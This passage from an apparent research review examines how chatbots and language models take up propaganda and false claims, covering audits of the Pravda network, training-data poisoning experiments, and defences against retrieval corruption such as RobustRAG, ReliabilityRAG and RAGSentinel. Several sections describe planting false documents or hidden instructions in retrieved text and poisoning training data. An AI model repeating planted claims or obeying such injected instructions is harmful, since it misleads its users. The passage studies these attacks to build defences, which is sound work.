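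All 34 citations came from prompts about obscure details. NewsGuard wrote five of these prompts, and the researchers wrote five more to match specific Pravda stories. Three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have affected all kinds of prompts, so they favour the data-void explanation.

The pattern fits a data void, but it doesn't rule out deliberate flooding, since a campaign would have the most influence where nobody else has written about the subject. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that Pravda republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the topic, so it doesn't seem to be targeting gaps. Whatever the network intends, the chatbot finds many pages that repeat one source and few or none that contradict it. Lawfare likewise attributes some failures to deliberate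 manipulation and others to falsehoods that spread until they reach search results.

NewsGuard has also pointed to missing sources. In its June 2025 audit, which found a failure rate of 40% on news claims, NewsGuard (2025) noted that reliable information was often scarce or arrived later than the false claims. (This rate counts unanswered questions as failures.)

The gap between 33% and 5% has several possible causes. The two teams tested different claims on different sets of chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using prompts designed to evade safety filters, for not publishing all its prompts, and for mixing repeated claims with claims that the chatbots had flagged as false, but the breakdown in The Decoder counts debunks separately. The 416 answers that Alyukov and colleagues collected come from only 13 prompts.

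Removing known propaganda sites from search results may not remove their claims. The Decoder reported that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda network's websites in March 2025 but later cited the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform.

### Audits from 2026

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in the news and found that the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time.

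A more informative audit followed in July. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran. For each claim, they asked a neutral question and a leading one, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They used no malicious prompts. The chatbots debunked the claims in about three quarters of their answers.

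NPR also put the questions to four search engines, which provides a comparison for the chatbots' failure rate. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically, and a chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all. The standard was generous to the search engines, since a page passed if it had one good link among several bad ones. The chatbots still failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the links did.

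Some answers fell in between. Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The claim came from a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation, and NPR did not count the answer as a debunk. Imitating a well-known outlet can be especially effective if models give such outlets extra weight.

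Google objected that many of the supposed failures contained useful context and that few people ask such questions. Microsoft's search engine stopped showing AI summaries for the failed questions that NPR had shared with the company, so nobody can repeat that part of the test under the original conditions. Chance also affects the results of a single run. When Alyukov and colleagues repeated their prompts, Gemini's answers differed in whether they supported the false claim in 17% of comparisons.

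In NPR's audit, Claude cited state-aligned media more often in answers that failed to debunk a claim than in answers that succeeded. These sources may have caused the failures, or Claude may have been able to find little else on those questions. An unpublished study by Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher whom NPR interviewed, supports the second explanation. It found more inaccurate answers where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would have to add a reliable page to the search results and ask the same question again, which is possible in an artificial web but not in a public chatbot.

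## Learning from a stream of conflicting reports

A false page in a search result affects only the conversation in which it appears. If a developer trains a model on that page, the page can affect answers to every user, because training changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. In each training step, the model predicts the words of a text, and a program adjusts the weights to make those words more probable. Two contradictory reports may appear thousands of steps apart, so the model never processes them together. When a user later asks about the subject, the model can't look up which outlet made which claim or how many others copied it.

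*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) describes models as often "oblivious" to the sources of what they know. Using synthetic data, the researchers linked an identifier to each training document, then trained a model to cite its sources by naming their identifiers.

Some information about timing does survive ordinary training. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained Llama 3.2 1B on six sets of facts, one after another. A simple classifier identified with about 90% accuracy whether the model had learned about something early or late, based on the model's internal activity. The six sets covered different people and things, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would be more likely to repeat the newer of two conflicting claims.

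Later training can also make a model forget a fact without contradicting it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained a model on one fact and then on ten others. The model still answered questions about the first fact correctly 8% to 9% of the time if the later facts were taught as repeated statements, and 44% to 48% of the time if they were taught with varied examples. To show that contradictory reports caused a model to lose a true belief, a study therefore needs a control with equally long training that doesn't contradict that belief.

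### Rising shares of false claims

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They paired each of 52 well-established facts, such as that hockey players hit a puck, with a plausible false version, such as that they hit a ball. They wrote both versions in several styles, including news, forum posts and academic prose, and varied the share of false texts.

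When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to 27% to 33% when half the texts were false, and to 55% to 64% when at least 90% were false. The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" whenever at least half the texts are false, which doesn't match these results. Answers that matched neither version stayed at roughly 25% to 35%, so the models mostly moved from the right answer to the wrong one.

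False answers thus rose roughly in proportion to false texts, but this may not mean that the models weighed conflicting reports. Churina and colleagues mention some "poisoned questions" among a mostly clean set in the 10% condition, which suggests that many facts may have appeared in only one version. If so, the rates mainly measure how often false training replaces an existing belief when no training text contradicts it. The training texts also contained only these facts, whereas ordinary training data would dilute them.

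### True and false answers in equal numbers

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested direct contradictions by training small models from scratch, so that they had no earlier knowledge to follow. Each mathematical problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so there was no majority to follow either.

In one condition, the errors were random. The largest of the four models, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution a higher probability than the wrong one in 87% of pairs. But this test favours the correct solution, because an average problem had 12 possible errors. A model that had learned only that half of all solutions are wrong might give the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and divide the other 0.5 among the errors, about 0.04 each. The correct solution would then be more probable in every pair,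 even though the model gave it no more probability than all the errors combined. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the possible errors. By this measure, the correct solution's share of the total probability was 59% for the largest model, a much smaller preference, and the three smaller models showed no preference.

In the other condition, every error of a given type followed one false rule. The models preferred the correct solution only 44% to 49% of the time, though the split was closer to even when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. Models slightly preferred the correct solution when the false rule was of a different kind, so consistency alone doesn't determine which solution they prefer. Still, training seems to offer little protection against false reports that agree with each other, at least in models this small.

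### From a false answer to a false decision

A model can repeat a false claim as it was worded in training but make little use of it elsewhere. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. They trained control models in the same way, but with the true capitals.

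They then tested the models with a guessing game. A simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight city cards, using only the model's answers to seven questions about whether the capital was in a given group of four. The table shows the results for three of the models.

| Model | Prefers the false capital when asked directly | False card chosen, true training | False card chosen, false training | Correct card chosen, true training | Correct card chosen, false training |
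|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |

Across all eight models, false training raised the choice of the false card by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The game hides some errors because the program can correct one wrong answer out of seven, but the gap was already present in the individual answers. On single questions that separated the two capitals, the smallest model favoured the false side on 42% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for models with true training. Accuracy in the game, however, fell by more than the false choices explain, because a mixture of true and false answers can point to a third city.

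Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people but charged only 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. After training on the posts, a Qwen3.5 model produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. The misleading wording led to such claims even when the researchers replaced the inflated number with 24, so a test of the number alone would not have detected the effect.

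A false claim can be harder to correct when a model learned it in training than when it read it in a prompt. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false claims, either in its instructions or by training it on 40,000 generated documents per claim. With both methods, the model used the claims in practical tasks. When another model argued against a claim over four turns, the trained model usually kept it, while the instructed one often gave it up. The trained beliefs were more fragile when they contradicted basic knowledge, such as the law of gravity.

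### Learning which sources to trust

A source's track record could still affect training if the model learned to recognise the source and learn more from its texts. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested this in two stages with Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers gave famous people made-up names and trained the model on statements linking each name to a person, such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each statement began with one of two random strings, standing for two sources. Statements from the first source always agreed with separate questions and answers about the same name, while statements from the second never did.

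In the second stage, the model saw new statements from both sources, without questions and answers to check them against. It later answered questions about the new names better when the statement had come from the reliable source. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it depended on the statement's word order. With the standard order, a classifier could not identify a statement's source from the model's internal activity. So a source's record may influence how much a model learns from it, even if the model can't identify the source afterwards.

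In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on directly contradictory biographies of 1,000 fictional people, with equal numbers in each style. The model preferred the newspaper-style version to the social media version 61% of the time, and the correctly spelled version to the misspelled one 60% of the time.

They then attributed biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some people, additional biographies without a named source supported the first group's version more often than the second's. For other people, the model saw just one biography from each group, and it tended to prefer the first group's version. When the additional biographies supported both groups equally, it had almost no preference.

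In both experiments, a source counted as "reliable" if it agreed with the rest of the training data. Such agreement is a useful sign of accuracy if the other texts are independent. But a network of sites that copy each other's claims could earn trust in the same way, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories might do so.

A more recent test found no such preference. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their training documents to name well-known people and institutions, fictional ones or none at all, which made no clear difference to how well the model learned the false claims. However, the documents all supported the same claim, so the test doesn't show whether credible sources have more influence than doubtful ones when the two disagree.

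### How news is copied

A model that learns continuously is likely to train on news reports, and many of these are copies. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* sampled 200,000 articles from 6,877 outlets, published from 2017 to 2019, and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The linked articles formed 12,243 groups, of which 7,550 spanned two outlets and 165 spanned more than ten.

The researchers classified 150 of the linked pairs, with an AI assistant drafting the labels. News agency stories accounted for 52 pairs, outlets with the same owner for 40, other licensed content for 22 and press releases for eight. One pair came from an aggregator, and the remaining 27 were false matches, mostly due to shared text such as login notices. Removing such text before the comparison left the overall share at 18.9%.

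### A learner that chooses what to believe

Some systems that train themselves on incoming claims select the ones that are most surprising to the model, because these are likely to be new. Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, tested this method on Qwen2.5 1.5B, training a small set of added weights and keeping the original weights fixed. The trained model asserted 84% to 93% of the false claims, depending on how many claims in the stream were false. A false claim is surprising when it contradicts a fact the model has already learned. In a separate comparison, the model absorbed 99.5% of such claims with selection by surprise and 88.9% with random selection.

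Metales and Grabenheinrich also tried rejecting claims that strongly contradicted the original model's knowledge. This method separated false claims about known facts from true claims about unfamiliar people fairly well, but it could hardly distinguish the false claims from correct updates.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* used the same learner with a stream of reports. Each run contained 500 true claims, half of them from a single source, and 171 false ones. The false claims spread in one of three ways: as one report with ten exact copies, as one report with ten reworded copies, or as two reports from sources that coordinated without copying each other.

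A simple counting rule that accepted any claim after three reports let in every copied false claim but only 25% of the true ones. Requiring two separate groups of copies raised the share of true claims accepted to 50%, but still let in 57% of the copied false ones. The copy detector missed 8% of lightly edited copies, and each missed copy looked like a new source. With ten copies, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, so an attacker gains by sending more copies.

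The main remedy was to show a language model only the earliest report from each group before it judged a claim. In this first version, a program simulated the errors of the detector that grouped the reports, drawing them at random from measured rates. The remedy reduced acceptance of copied false claims by 10 to 24 percentage points across four judges. It did nothing against reworded copies, because the detector compared only the text.

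### Filtering reworded copies

The researchers then added a test for new information. It treats a later report as a copy if fewer than 40% of its names, numbers, dates and quotations are missing from the earlier one. They inserted the claims into 15,084 real articles and ran both detectors on them. The table shows the share of claims each rule accepted.

| Rule | True claims | False, copied | False, reworded | False, reworded with invented details | False, two coordinated sources |
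|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4 sees all reports | 51% | 57% | 67% | 67% | 62% |
| phi4 sees one per group | 49% | 9% | 14% | 34% | 61% |
| Llama 3.2 3B sees all reports | 34% | 56% | 62% | 62% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 3B sees one per group | 24% | 7% | 9% | 25% | 30% |
| Two groups needed, no judge | 50% | 1% | 10% | 45% | 99% |

The filter kept out most of the copied and reworded false claims. Invented details made it less effective, because a fictional witness or figure looks like independent reporting. The result for exact copies is partly circular, because the researchers used the same text detector to find the groups of articles that carried them. The results for reworded copies don't have this problem.

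Acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama, which had relied more on repetition to accept true claims as well as false ones. Neither judge was reliable to begin with, and phi4 rejected about half of the true claims even when it was given every report.

These percentages cover only what the judges accepted, and the judges saw each outlet's name and the sentence with the claim, not the article. The researchers also measured the effect on the learner's weights by training it on the accepted claims and testing it afterwards. With phi4 as judge, the filter reduced the share of false claims about invented people that the learner absorbed from 82% to 16% for exact copies, from 93% to 26% for reworded copies and from 93% to 50% for copies with invented details.

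Repetition mainly affected the judges. In the first version of the stream, a learner that trained on every report absorbed 86% of the false claims about invented people, and one that accepted each claim only once absorbed 83%. But the second learner also saw claims more than once, because the system mixed accepted claims into later training.

Ordinary journalism may be harder to filter than machine rewriting. In a test on 63 pairs of real articles with a common source, the detector of new information flagged only 17% as copies, because journalists usually add details of their own. It wrongly flagged one of 100 independent pairs.

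The filter had almost no effect against coordinated sources, because there were no copies to remove. For Llama, it removed copies of true claims and left the coordinated false ones, so the overall false share of accepted claims rose from 23% to 30%.

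## Tests of remedies

The filter for copied news reports removes evidence before it reaches the model. Other remedies keep the evidence and change the instruction, how the prompt presents the evidence, the model or the method for combining answers.

### Restating the evidence and adding a rule

Some Qwen models hardly changed their answers when Zhang and colleagues swapped two sources' records. To find out whether a different prompt would make the records count, they ran all 500 of their scenarios on Qwen3.5 9B, Qwen3.5 27B and Qwen3.6 27B in five conditions:

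- Original: the scenario as before.
- Irrelevant text: the scenario plus text of matching length that has no bearing on the question.
- Restatement: the scenario plus a prose summary of the relevant facts, such as each source's record, the origin of each report and the time of the event.
- Organised record: the same facts, arranged by source and by how the reports depend on each other.
- Record and rule: the organised record plus a general rule for weighting evidence, which favours neither answer.

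The table shows the results for the two larger models in percentage points. The order effect is its size regardless of direction.

| Condition | Record swap effect, Qwen3.5 27B | Record swap effect, Qwen3.6 27B | Text order effect, Qwen3.5 27B | Text order effect, Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 4.6 | 41.8 | 26.7 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.2 | 0.8 | 16.0 | 11.7 |
| Restatement | 25.6 | 13.6 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
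| Organised record | 25.2 | 17.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Record and rule | 64.4 | 65.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Restating facts that were already in the prompt made both models rely more on the records. Organising the facts added little, but the rule raised the swap effect by a further 39.2 points in one model and 47.2 in the other. The order effect also fell sharply, though irrelevant text alone produced most of that fall.

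In the 9B model, the swap effect never exceeded 0.6 points, but the rule raised the effect of a separate observation from 36.2 to 58.2 points. All four altered prompts also made this model more sensitive to text order, so a prompt that helps a larger model can make a smaller one worse.

All three models still answered every settled case correctly. The larger swap effects show that the models relied more on the records, but not necessarily that they judged better. Instructing Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to count each source once made their answers worse unless the reports were copies. Zhang and colleagues also took the records and origins from their own scenarios. With real documents, someone would have to find this information first.

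### Warning a model about repetition

Schuster and colleagues tried a warning that told the models to identify the sources behind each option, assess their credibility and ignore simple repetition, without restating any facts. This moved the answers back towards the more credible source. It had more effect when one user's table appeared twice than when two users had each posted a table, which is sensible because a second user might add evidence but a repeated table does not. In most cases, though, the models did not return to their original ranking of the sources.

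This result is closer to Zhang and colleagues' than it seems, because the two studies set different standards. Even with the rule, the larger Qwen models' swap effects were about 35 points smaller than that of a model that always follows the better record.

A system can also account for credibility before the model reads any documents. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a search system that adjusts each document's ranking according to its source type, using reliability values that the researchers set by hand. In a test with 120 health documents, the share of relevant documents among the top five results rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The measure of adversarial documents retrieved fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, so the method improved relevance much more than it protected against planted text.

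### Training a model to disregard repetition

Schuster and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. They used distillation, in which a "student" model learns to match the probabilities of a "teacher". The teacher was the original Gemma, and the student was the same model with a small set of trainable weights added. For each pair of conflicting tables, they wrote a plain prompt, which showed each table once, and a repeated prompt, which showed one of them twice. The training minimised

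loss = 0.2 × D(teacher on plain, student on plain) + 0.8 × D(teacher on plain, student on repeated)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The term weighted 0.2 penalises the student for changing its answers to plain prompts, which helps preserve its existing source preferences. The term weighted 0.8 penalises it for answering a repeated prompt differently from how the teacher answered the plain one.

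Suppose the teacher gives the government's answer a probability of 0.53 on the plain prompt. The untrained student gives the same answer there, so the term weighted 0.2 is zero. If repeating the social media table lowers the student's probability to 0.20, the other divergence is

0.53 × ln(0.53 / 0.20) + 0.47 × ln(0.47 / 0.80) = 0.27

This adds 0.8 × 0.27, or about 0.21, to the loss. The student can reduce it only by moving its answer to the repeated prompt back towards 0.53.

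The researchers trained the model on 1,500 pairs of tables about 12 entities, attributed to newspapers and named people. For the last 200 steps, they used only the divergence on plain prompts, to restore more of the original preferences. They then tested the model on 361 other entities with government and social media sources, using a prompt that asked it to consider the sources' credibility.

When a government table was paired with one that had no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government table (21.5 of 29.6 points). When the other table came from social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points and the preference for the government table rose from 3.4 to 9.1, so the model still slightly favored the government's answer even when the social media table appeared twice.

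These figures measure the combined effect of the training and the credibility prompt in only one small model. The method also preserves the teacher's source preferences whether or not they are justified. The trained model also treated two users with separate tables more like two users named above one table. Giving the second table less weight would be a mistake if the second user had found the date independently.

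### Correcting a preference for early evidence

In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed a model's internal activity without training it. They collected 5,781 cases of six types. Three types have a right answer: misinformation, faulty reasoning (which they call inferential conflict) and statements that are true at different times. The other three need a balanced summary: answers at different levels of detail, opposing perspectives, and different people or things with the same name.

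Researchers measured balance by giving a small separate model different combinations of the evidence and calculating the probability it assigned to the summary with each. They used these probabilities to estimate how much each piece of evidence had contributed to the summary. In Llama 3.1 8B's summaries about different things with the same name, the first piece contributed 69% on average, although these cases had about three pieces each. All seven models tested relied too much on the first piece, and whichever piece came first still dominated after the evidence was shuffled.

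To correct this, Yang and colleagues ran the model on each piece of evidence separately, recorded its internal state at every layer and averaged the results. They then ran it on all the pieces together and recorded its state again. They averaged the difference between the two over a fifth of the cases and shifted the model's internal state in that direction as it generated later answers. The table shows the effect of applying this shift at every token. Higher accuracy and lower imbalance are better.

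| Type of conflict | Measure | Llama 3.1 8B, before and after | gpt-oss 20B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | Accuracy | 24.8% → 37.0% | 35.7% → 45.7% |
| Misinformation | Accuracy | 27.5% → 35.4% | 51.8% → 56.0% |
| Different times | Accuracy | 19.5% → 38.7% | 63.2% → 64.1% |
| Same name | Imbalance | 41.5 → 30.8 | 39.8 → 28.8 |
| Levels of detail | Imbalance | 34.4 → 25.8 | 21.8 → 24.0 |
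| Perspectives | Imbalance | 36.9 → 27.7 | 34.5 → 32.0 |

The method improved every result except one. On questions with a right answer, the evidence supported a slightly smaller share of the models' statements. For Llama, this share fell by 1.3 to 4.7 points.

It is less clear whether the gains in accuracy came from correcting the preference for early evidence. Prompts with one document and prompts with several also differ in length and in whether they contain a conflict, so the shift may alter more than the effect of position. Yang and colleagues compared the shift with an existing method that strengthens a model's general use of context. For Llama, that method produced more than half of the shift's gain on all three types of question with a right answer.

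Equal attention isn't always the right goal, since a false document deserves less weight than a true one. The method also requires access to a model's internal activity, so users of closed models can't apply it.

### Answering from each document separately

A planted document can influence how a model reads the other documents in its context, for example by including an instruction to ignore them. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, a system that prevents this by having the model answer the question from each passage separately. A program then combines the answers.

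For multiple-choice questions, the program takes a majority vote, which guarantees that a planted page can't change the answer if the lead is large enough. Suppose a search returns ten pages on Sarah Kim's date of birth. An attacker who plants one page pushes out one honest page and adds one vote. If six of the nine remaining pages give 1986 and three give another year, the planted page can at worst make the vote 6 to 4, whatever it contains.

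Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest." One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from the answers, counts each keyword at most once per passage, and prompts the model to write a final answer from the frequent ones. Another runs the model on each passage separately and adds up the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. In both versions, a planted passage can shift the totals by only a limited amount.

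When one of ten passages was planted, Xiang and colleagues' system, tested with Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, could guarantee correct answers to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions. When five were planted, it could not guarantee any correct answers. The system took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as putting all the passages in one prompt.

### Why voting fails against a biased majority

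Suppose that six of the ten pages give 1987 and four give 1986. The vote goes to 1987 even if the model reads every page correctly. Now suppose that the six pages are copies of one post, the other four are independent, and every source is right 80% of the time. The four independent pages favour 1986 by 4⁴, or 256 to 1, while the six copies together favour 1987 by only 4 to 1. The correct odds are therefore 64 to 1 in favour of 1986.

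Reading the pages separately doesn't help here, because the program still has no information about their origins. A copy filter would solve the problem only if it detected that the six pages were copies.

The false pages don't need to be a majority of the results. Xiang and colleagues point out that honest pages can't outvote planted ones if they say nothing useful about the question. On an obscure subject with two useful pages, three planted pages would be enough.

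### Selecting a consistent group

Answering from each document separately has another drawback, because some questions require facts from several documents. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, tested RobustRAG on three small open models without an attack. Its accuracy was 16 to 21 points lower than an ordinary system's on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining documents, and 6 to 11 points lower on Natural Questions, a set of Google queries.

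*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to choose documents, which the model then reads together. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and a program finds the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two groups are equally large, the program chooses the one with the higher-ranked search results. The table compares the methods on GPT-4o mini with ten documents. In the attack conditions, one of the ten contained planted instructions. The biography scores are a model's ratings out of 100.

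| Method | Natural Questions, no attack | Attack in first document | Attack in last document | Biographies, no attack | Attack in last document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All documents together | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% | 81.0 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG with keywords | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% | 61.2 | 61.4 |
| Largest consistent group | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% | 80.1 | 79.0 |

Selecting a consistent group preserved nearly all the accuracy of the ordinary system and resisted the attack at least as well as RobustRAG. If the contradiction checks were perfect, the method would select exactly the honest documents whenever fewer than half of the documents were corrupt. The proof for imperfect checks requires a large number of documents, of which at most a fifth are corrupt. It also assumes that the honest documents agree with each other, which they often don't on disputed questions.

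RAGSentinel, Quan and colleagues' own system, filters documents without generating separate answers. It runs a separate model on the question with each document and records how the document changes that model's internal state. It then subtracts the change that all the documents share, which mostly reflects the topic, and keeps the documents closest to the consensus, up to half of the total.

With one planted document among ten, at most 11% of attacks produced the attacker's answer in each main test. The system took about twice as long as an ordinary one, while RobustRAG took five to seven times as long. But discarding half the documents can remove useful evidence. Without an attack, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 78% to 71% on Natural Questions and from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA.

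A lower attack success rate doesn't guarantee more correct answers. In one attack on Llama 3.1 8B using Natural Questions, the model gave the attacker's answer 3% of the time and the right answer 68% of the time when defended by RAGSentinel. With TrustRAG, an earlier method that also uses the model's own knowledge, it gave the attacker's answer 9% of the time but the right answer 80% of the time.

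Most of these tests involve a small minority of bad documents. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which combines internal representations of small groups of documents, plants one text among eight by default. When Quan and colleagues planted four or more documents among ten, RAGSentinel gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one, so it failed before the planted documents became a majority.

### Rewarding informative agreement

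A source can agree with others without providing any information, for example by rejecting every claim. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, designed a score that gives no credit for this. A program splits the sources into two groups. A model summarises each group and breaks the summary into claims, then determines whether each source in the other group supports, contradicts or ignores each claim. A source therefore can't influence the claims used to judge it. For each pair of sources, the score is

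agreement on the same claim − agreement on different claims

Two sources' score is the rate at which they agree on the same claim minus the rate at which their verdicts on different claims match. Two sources that reject everything score 1 − 1 = 0. If half the claims are true and two independent sources each judge 80% of them correctly, they agree on the same claim with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and on different claims with probability 0.5, so they score 0.18. The program averages these scores for each source, drops sources whose average is below a threshold and summarises the rest.

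Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a source gets the highest expected score by reporting honestly. One assumption is that the sources are independent. Copies violate it and can score higher as a result. Two copies of an 80% reliable source agree on every claim, so they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, more than the independent sources. Another assumption is that the other sources are informative on average. If most of them repeated the same false story, an honest source could score below zero.

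In the main experiment, each question had five accurate sources and two false ones, one of which contained instructions aimed at the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran every step. The table shows how often the summary gave the right answer.

| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of all sources | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Instruction to include only majority claims | 27.5% | 30.2% |
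| Filter for claims with majority support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Filter for sources by informative agreement | 72.3% | 77.1% |

The method produces a large gain and costs about $0.07 per question. However, a model wrote all five accurate sources from the same reference text, so the test doesn't show how the method would work when a few independent sources contradict many copied ones.

A second experiment used four sources that rejected every claim and outnumbered the truthful ones. Scoring sources by agreement with the majority ranked these four highest, and only 9.5% of the summaries were right. With the new score, 74.2% of the summaries were right. Jiang and colleagues had lowered the threshold for excluding sources from 0.06 to 0.01 because the truthful sources' scores averaged about 0.03.

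They also tested 43 questions with real web pages, adding hidden instructions to one inaccurate page per question. The method answered 65.9% correctly, compared with 46.3% for an ordinary summary. It gave clearly lower scores to the pages with hidden instructions, averaging 0.021. Deceptive pages without such instructions scored 0.047, almost the same as the lowest-scoring group of truthful pages at 0.049.
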